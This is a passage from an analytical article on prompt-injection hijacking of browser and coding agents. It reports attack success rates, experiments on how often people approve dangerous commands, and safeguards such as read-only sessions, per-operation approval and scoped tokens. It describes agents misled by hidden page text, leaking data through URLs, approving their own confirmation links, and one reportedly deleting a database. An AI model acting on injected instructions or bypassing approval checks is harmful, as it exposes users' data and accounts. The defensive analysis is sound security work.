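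*Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* reports that hijacking attacks on the previous model, Opus 4.8, had a success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The test used 129 web environments kept out of the model's training and an attacker that adapted its attempts.

Earlier figures came from different tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude-for-Chrome Pilot, Warns of Security Risks* reports that safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% in the 2025 pilot. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported success rates of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with safeguards and 8.0% without. The jump from 8.0% to 31.5% for a newer model probably reflects stronger attacks, so these figures don't form a single trend.

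Comparisons between companies are rarer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on coding agents connected to a browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 with Anthropic's automated review on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automated review on and 19.03% without it.

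Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection and didn't test the protections in either company's Chrome extension. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its review system. The results are therefore better evidence about the models than about the products people use in their browsers.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes another comparison, which covers prompt injection in general, not just in browsers. The success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%. An attacker who can post comments on many pages gets many attempts, so the single-attempt rate can understate the risk.

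### How often people approve

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated review blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%) and missed only six that a person caught.

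The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated review. A command line is also harder to read than a prompt like "Send this message to Ana?" Still, the decline resembles what researchers found with repeated security warnings.

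Anthropic said in October 2026 that automated review would become the default in most of its apps. More users will then depend on a check that they don't perform and that websites can't see.

### A read-only session

A site could start a session as read-only and require the user to unlock it before the first change. In the example of the developer's morning, the agent could have summarized her mail and the pull requests, but she would have had to unlock the session before it could send a reply, order paper or merge a pull request.

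This stops direct harm on the protected site but not leaks. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox and an ordinary GitHub session could copy a private email into a public comment. It could also leak information just by opening a web address that contains that information. Chrome guards against this by opening addresses generated by the model only if they are already public.

The unlocking step can also undo the benefit. If one fingerprint allows every kind of change for an hour, the session works like sudo mode with a longer list of gated actions. If it allows only one change, the developer has to return to the computer for each reply.

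Each site would have to decide which of its requests count as reading. Viewing a recovery code, for example, changes nothing but can give someone lasting access. The site would also need a way to distinguish the agent from the user, since they normally share a cookie. Otherwise, the user's own tabs would become read-only too.

A browser could enforce some read-only limits without the sites' help, and Chrome's design includes read-only origins. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on identities for software and AI, suggests read-only copies of sessions, or an intermediary that removes cookies and blocks risky actions, but says there is no universal standard yet. Read-only logins are still mostly hypothetical on ordinary mail and shopping sites.

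### A declared agent

A site could apply stricter rules to requests that an agent has declared as its own. For instance, it could let a person send email freely but require a passkey before an agent emails a new address. People would avoid the extra prompts, and the site wouldn't have to guess from mouse movements whether a person or an agent is acting.

Some agents already identify themselves through Web Bot Auth, the signing standard described earlier. In 2025, Simon Willison found such a signature on a request from ChatGPT's agent. The request's user agent string described an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, so a site that checked only that string would have missed the agent. Cloudflare also runs cloud browsers for developers and adds identifying headers to their requests that customers can't configure, according to its *Automatic request headers*.

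Sites can use these declarations to block an agent or let it in, and OpenAI gives site owners instructions for allowing its cloud browser. Requiring a passkey for certain actions would take more work, because the site would have to connect the declaration to each of its checkpoints.

Requests from an agent in the user's own browser are harder to mark, because the user's requests come from the same browser and it would have to mark only those the agent caused. Chrome evidently has some of the information needed, since it labels the agent's background pages in the history. If the browser added the mark, a hidden instruction on a page couldn't remove it by manipulating the model.

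Stricter checks, like blocking, would discourage makers from declaring their agents. The website security vendor cside argues that many agents already have no incentive to identify themselves. A user whose agent stopped at every declared checkpoint might also switch to one that didn't identify itself.

### Approval for one named operation

Another proposal is to extend the banks' method to other actions, so that the user approves one operation in a place the agent doesn't control. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a tutorial from a company that sells login systems, shows how a developer could build this for an agent that calls a service directly. In its main example, the agent tries to delete a copy of a company's system called "staging-old":

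1. The service doesn't delete anything. It stores the request and gives the agent a link for the user.
2. The user opens the link and logs in again. The page shows the operation and the name of the system.
3. She approves, and the service records the approval.
4. The agent repeats the request with the approval's number.
5. The service checks that the user, the operation and its details are the same as before. It also checks that nobody has used the approval and that less than five minutes have passed since the request.

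An approval for "staging-old" therefore can't be used to delete the live system. The service stores a hash of the details so it can compare them. The tutorial's code correctly hashes simple details like a name, but it would leave out most nested details. A developer who reused it for more complicated requests could repeat NatWest's mistake of protecting only part of what the user approved.

The design assumes that the agent isn't in the browser where the user approves requests. The agent in the developer's browser could open the link and press the button itself, unless the new login required something out of its reach, such as a touch on a security key. Showing the request on her phone would solve this for most agents and give her a display that the agent can't alter.

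WorkOS chose a link because few agents handle the RFC 9470 challenge properly. It warns that an agent that doesn't recognize the challenge may treat it as an ordinary error and try something else, including a similar function the developer forgot to protect.

Only the site has to adopt this method, and WorkOS, which has a product to sell, says that services for agents are moving towards it. However, it interrupts the user for every protected operation. The screen also has to show the details that matter. A developer who sees "Merge pull request 214" knows which operation they are approving, but not that the change contains an attacker's build script.

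### Separate accounts and scoped tokens

The user can also keep the agent out of her session. In an organization on GitHub, for example, she could give the agent its own account with a role that lets it sort pull requests but not change code. The agent could still label the attacker's pull request as ready, but GitHub would not let it merge the code, whatever the description said. She could also remove the agent's account without logging out of her own.

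A scoped token similarly limits a program that connects directly to a service. If the token allows only reading a mailbox, the service rejects any attempt to send mail. The service enforces this limit itself, unlike the makers' confirmations, so a misled model can't bypass it.

Sites have offered both for years, which makes this the most widely deployed of the four proposals. OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the cloud browser when one supports the task, but ChatGPT may use both. If the cloud browser is logged in to the same mailbox as the app, the agent can still use the browser to send messages that its token wouldn't allow.

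The available limits often still allow too much. A Gmail delegate can't change the account's password but can read, send and delete mail, which is enough to cause most of the problems in the examples above. A token that lets an agent send one message usually lets it send any message. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database reportedly had a token with even broader permissions.

A token can also have fewer checkpoints than a session. For example, Salesforce's check on report exports doesn't apply to programs with their own credentials.

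Setting this up takes effort, and many shops have no separate role for a customer's assistant. Company controls don't necessarily fill the gap. Berschadski says an agent in Chrome can't access data that the employee isn't authorized to access, but the agent can still do everything the employee can.

Websites have also begun to offer functions directly to agents, which OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* calls site tools. A shop could offer a tool that can only reorder a previous purchase to the usual address. OpenAI warns that site tools may do things the web page can't, which brings new risks. A narrow tool would limit the agent only if the agent couldn't also use the ordinary page.

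### When every step needs a person

The main argument against more tiers is that people use agents to avoid doing each step themselves. The developer's morning included 15 actions that were hard to undo, counting the replies, the forwarded invoice, the order, and the GitHub merges, answer and release. At 20 seconds each, approving them would take only five minutes, but she would have to stay near the computer for the whole task, and an overnight job would stop at the first prompt.

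People who get too many prompts also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In the experiment with dangerous commands, a prompt that appeared after 50 others was less than a third as effective as one that appeared early. Adding checkpoints to harmless actions can therefore make the checkpoints on dangerous actions less effective.

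An agent can instead ask once about the whole task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. They seem to give plans more thought, although many may reject a plan because it is poor rather than unsafe. Claude's older browser panel also shows a plan, which lists the sites Claude intends to use, and asks again before Claude goes to any others. But the developer would have approved a plan to merge simple pull requests before either the developer or the agent knew what the attacker's pull request contained.

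WorkOS instead suggests requiring approval only for actions that destroy data, move money, change who has access or reach customers. In the developer's morning, this would cover the paper and the release, and arguably the merges, since a merged change can give someone access. It would leave out most of the nine replies, and a misled agent could use just one of those to send a private document to the wrong person.
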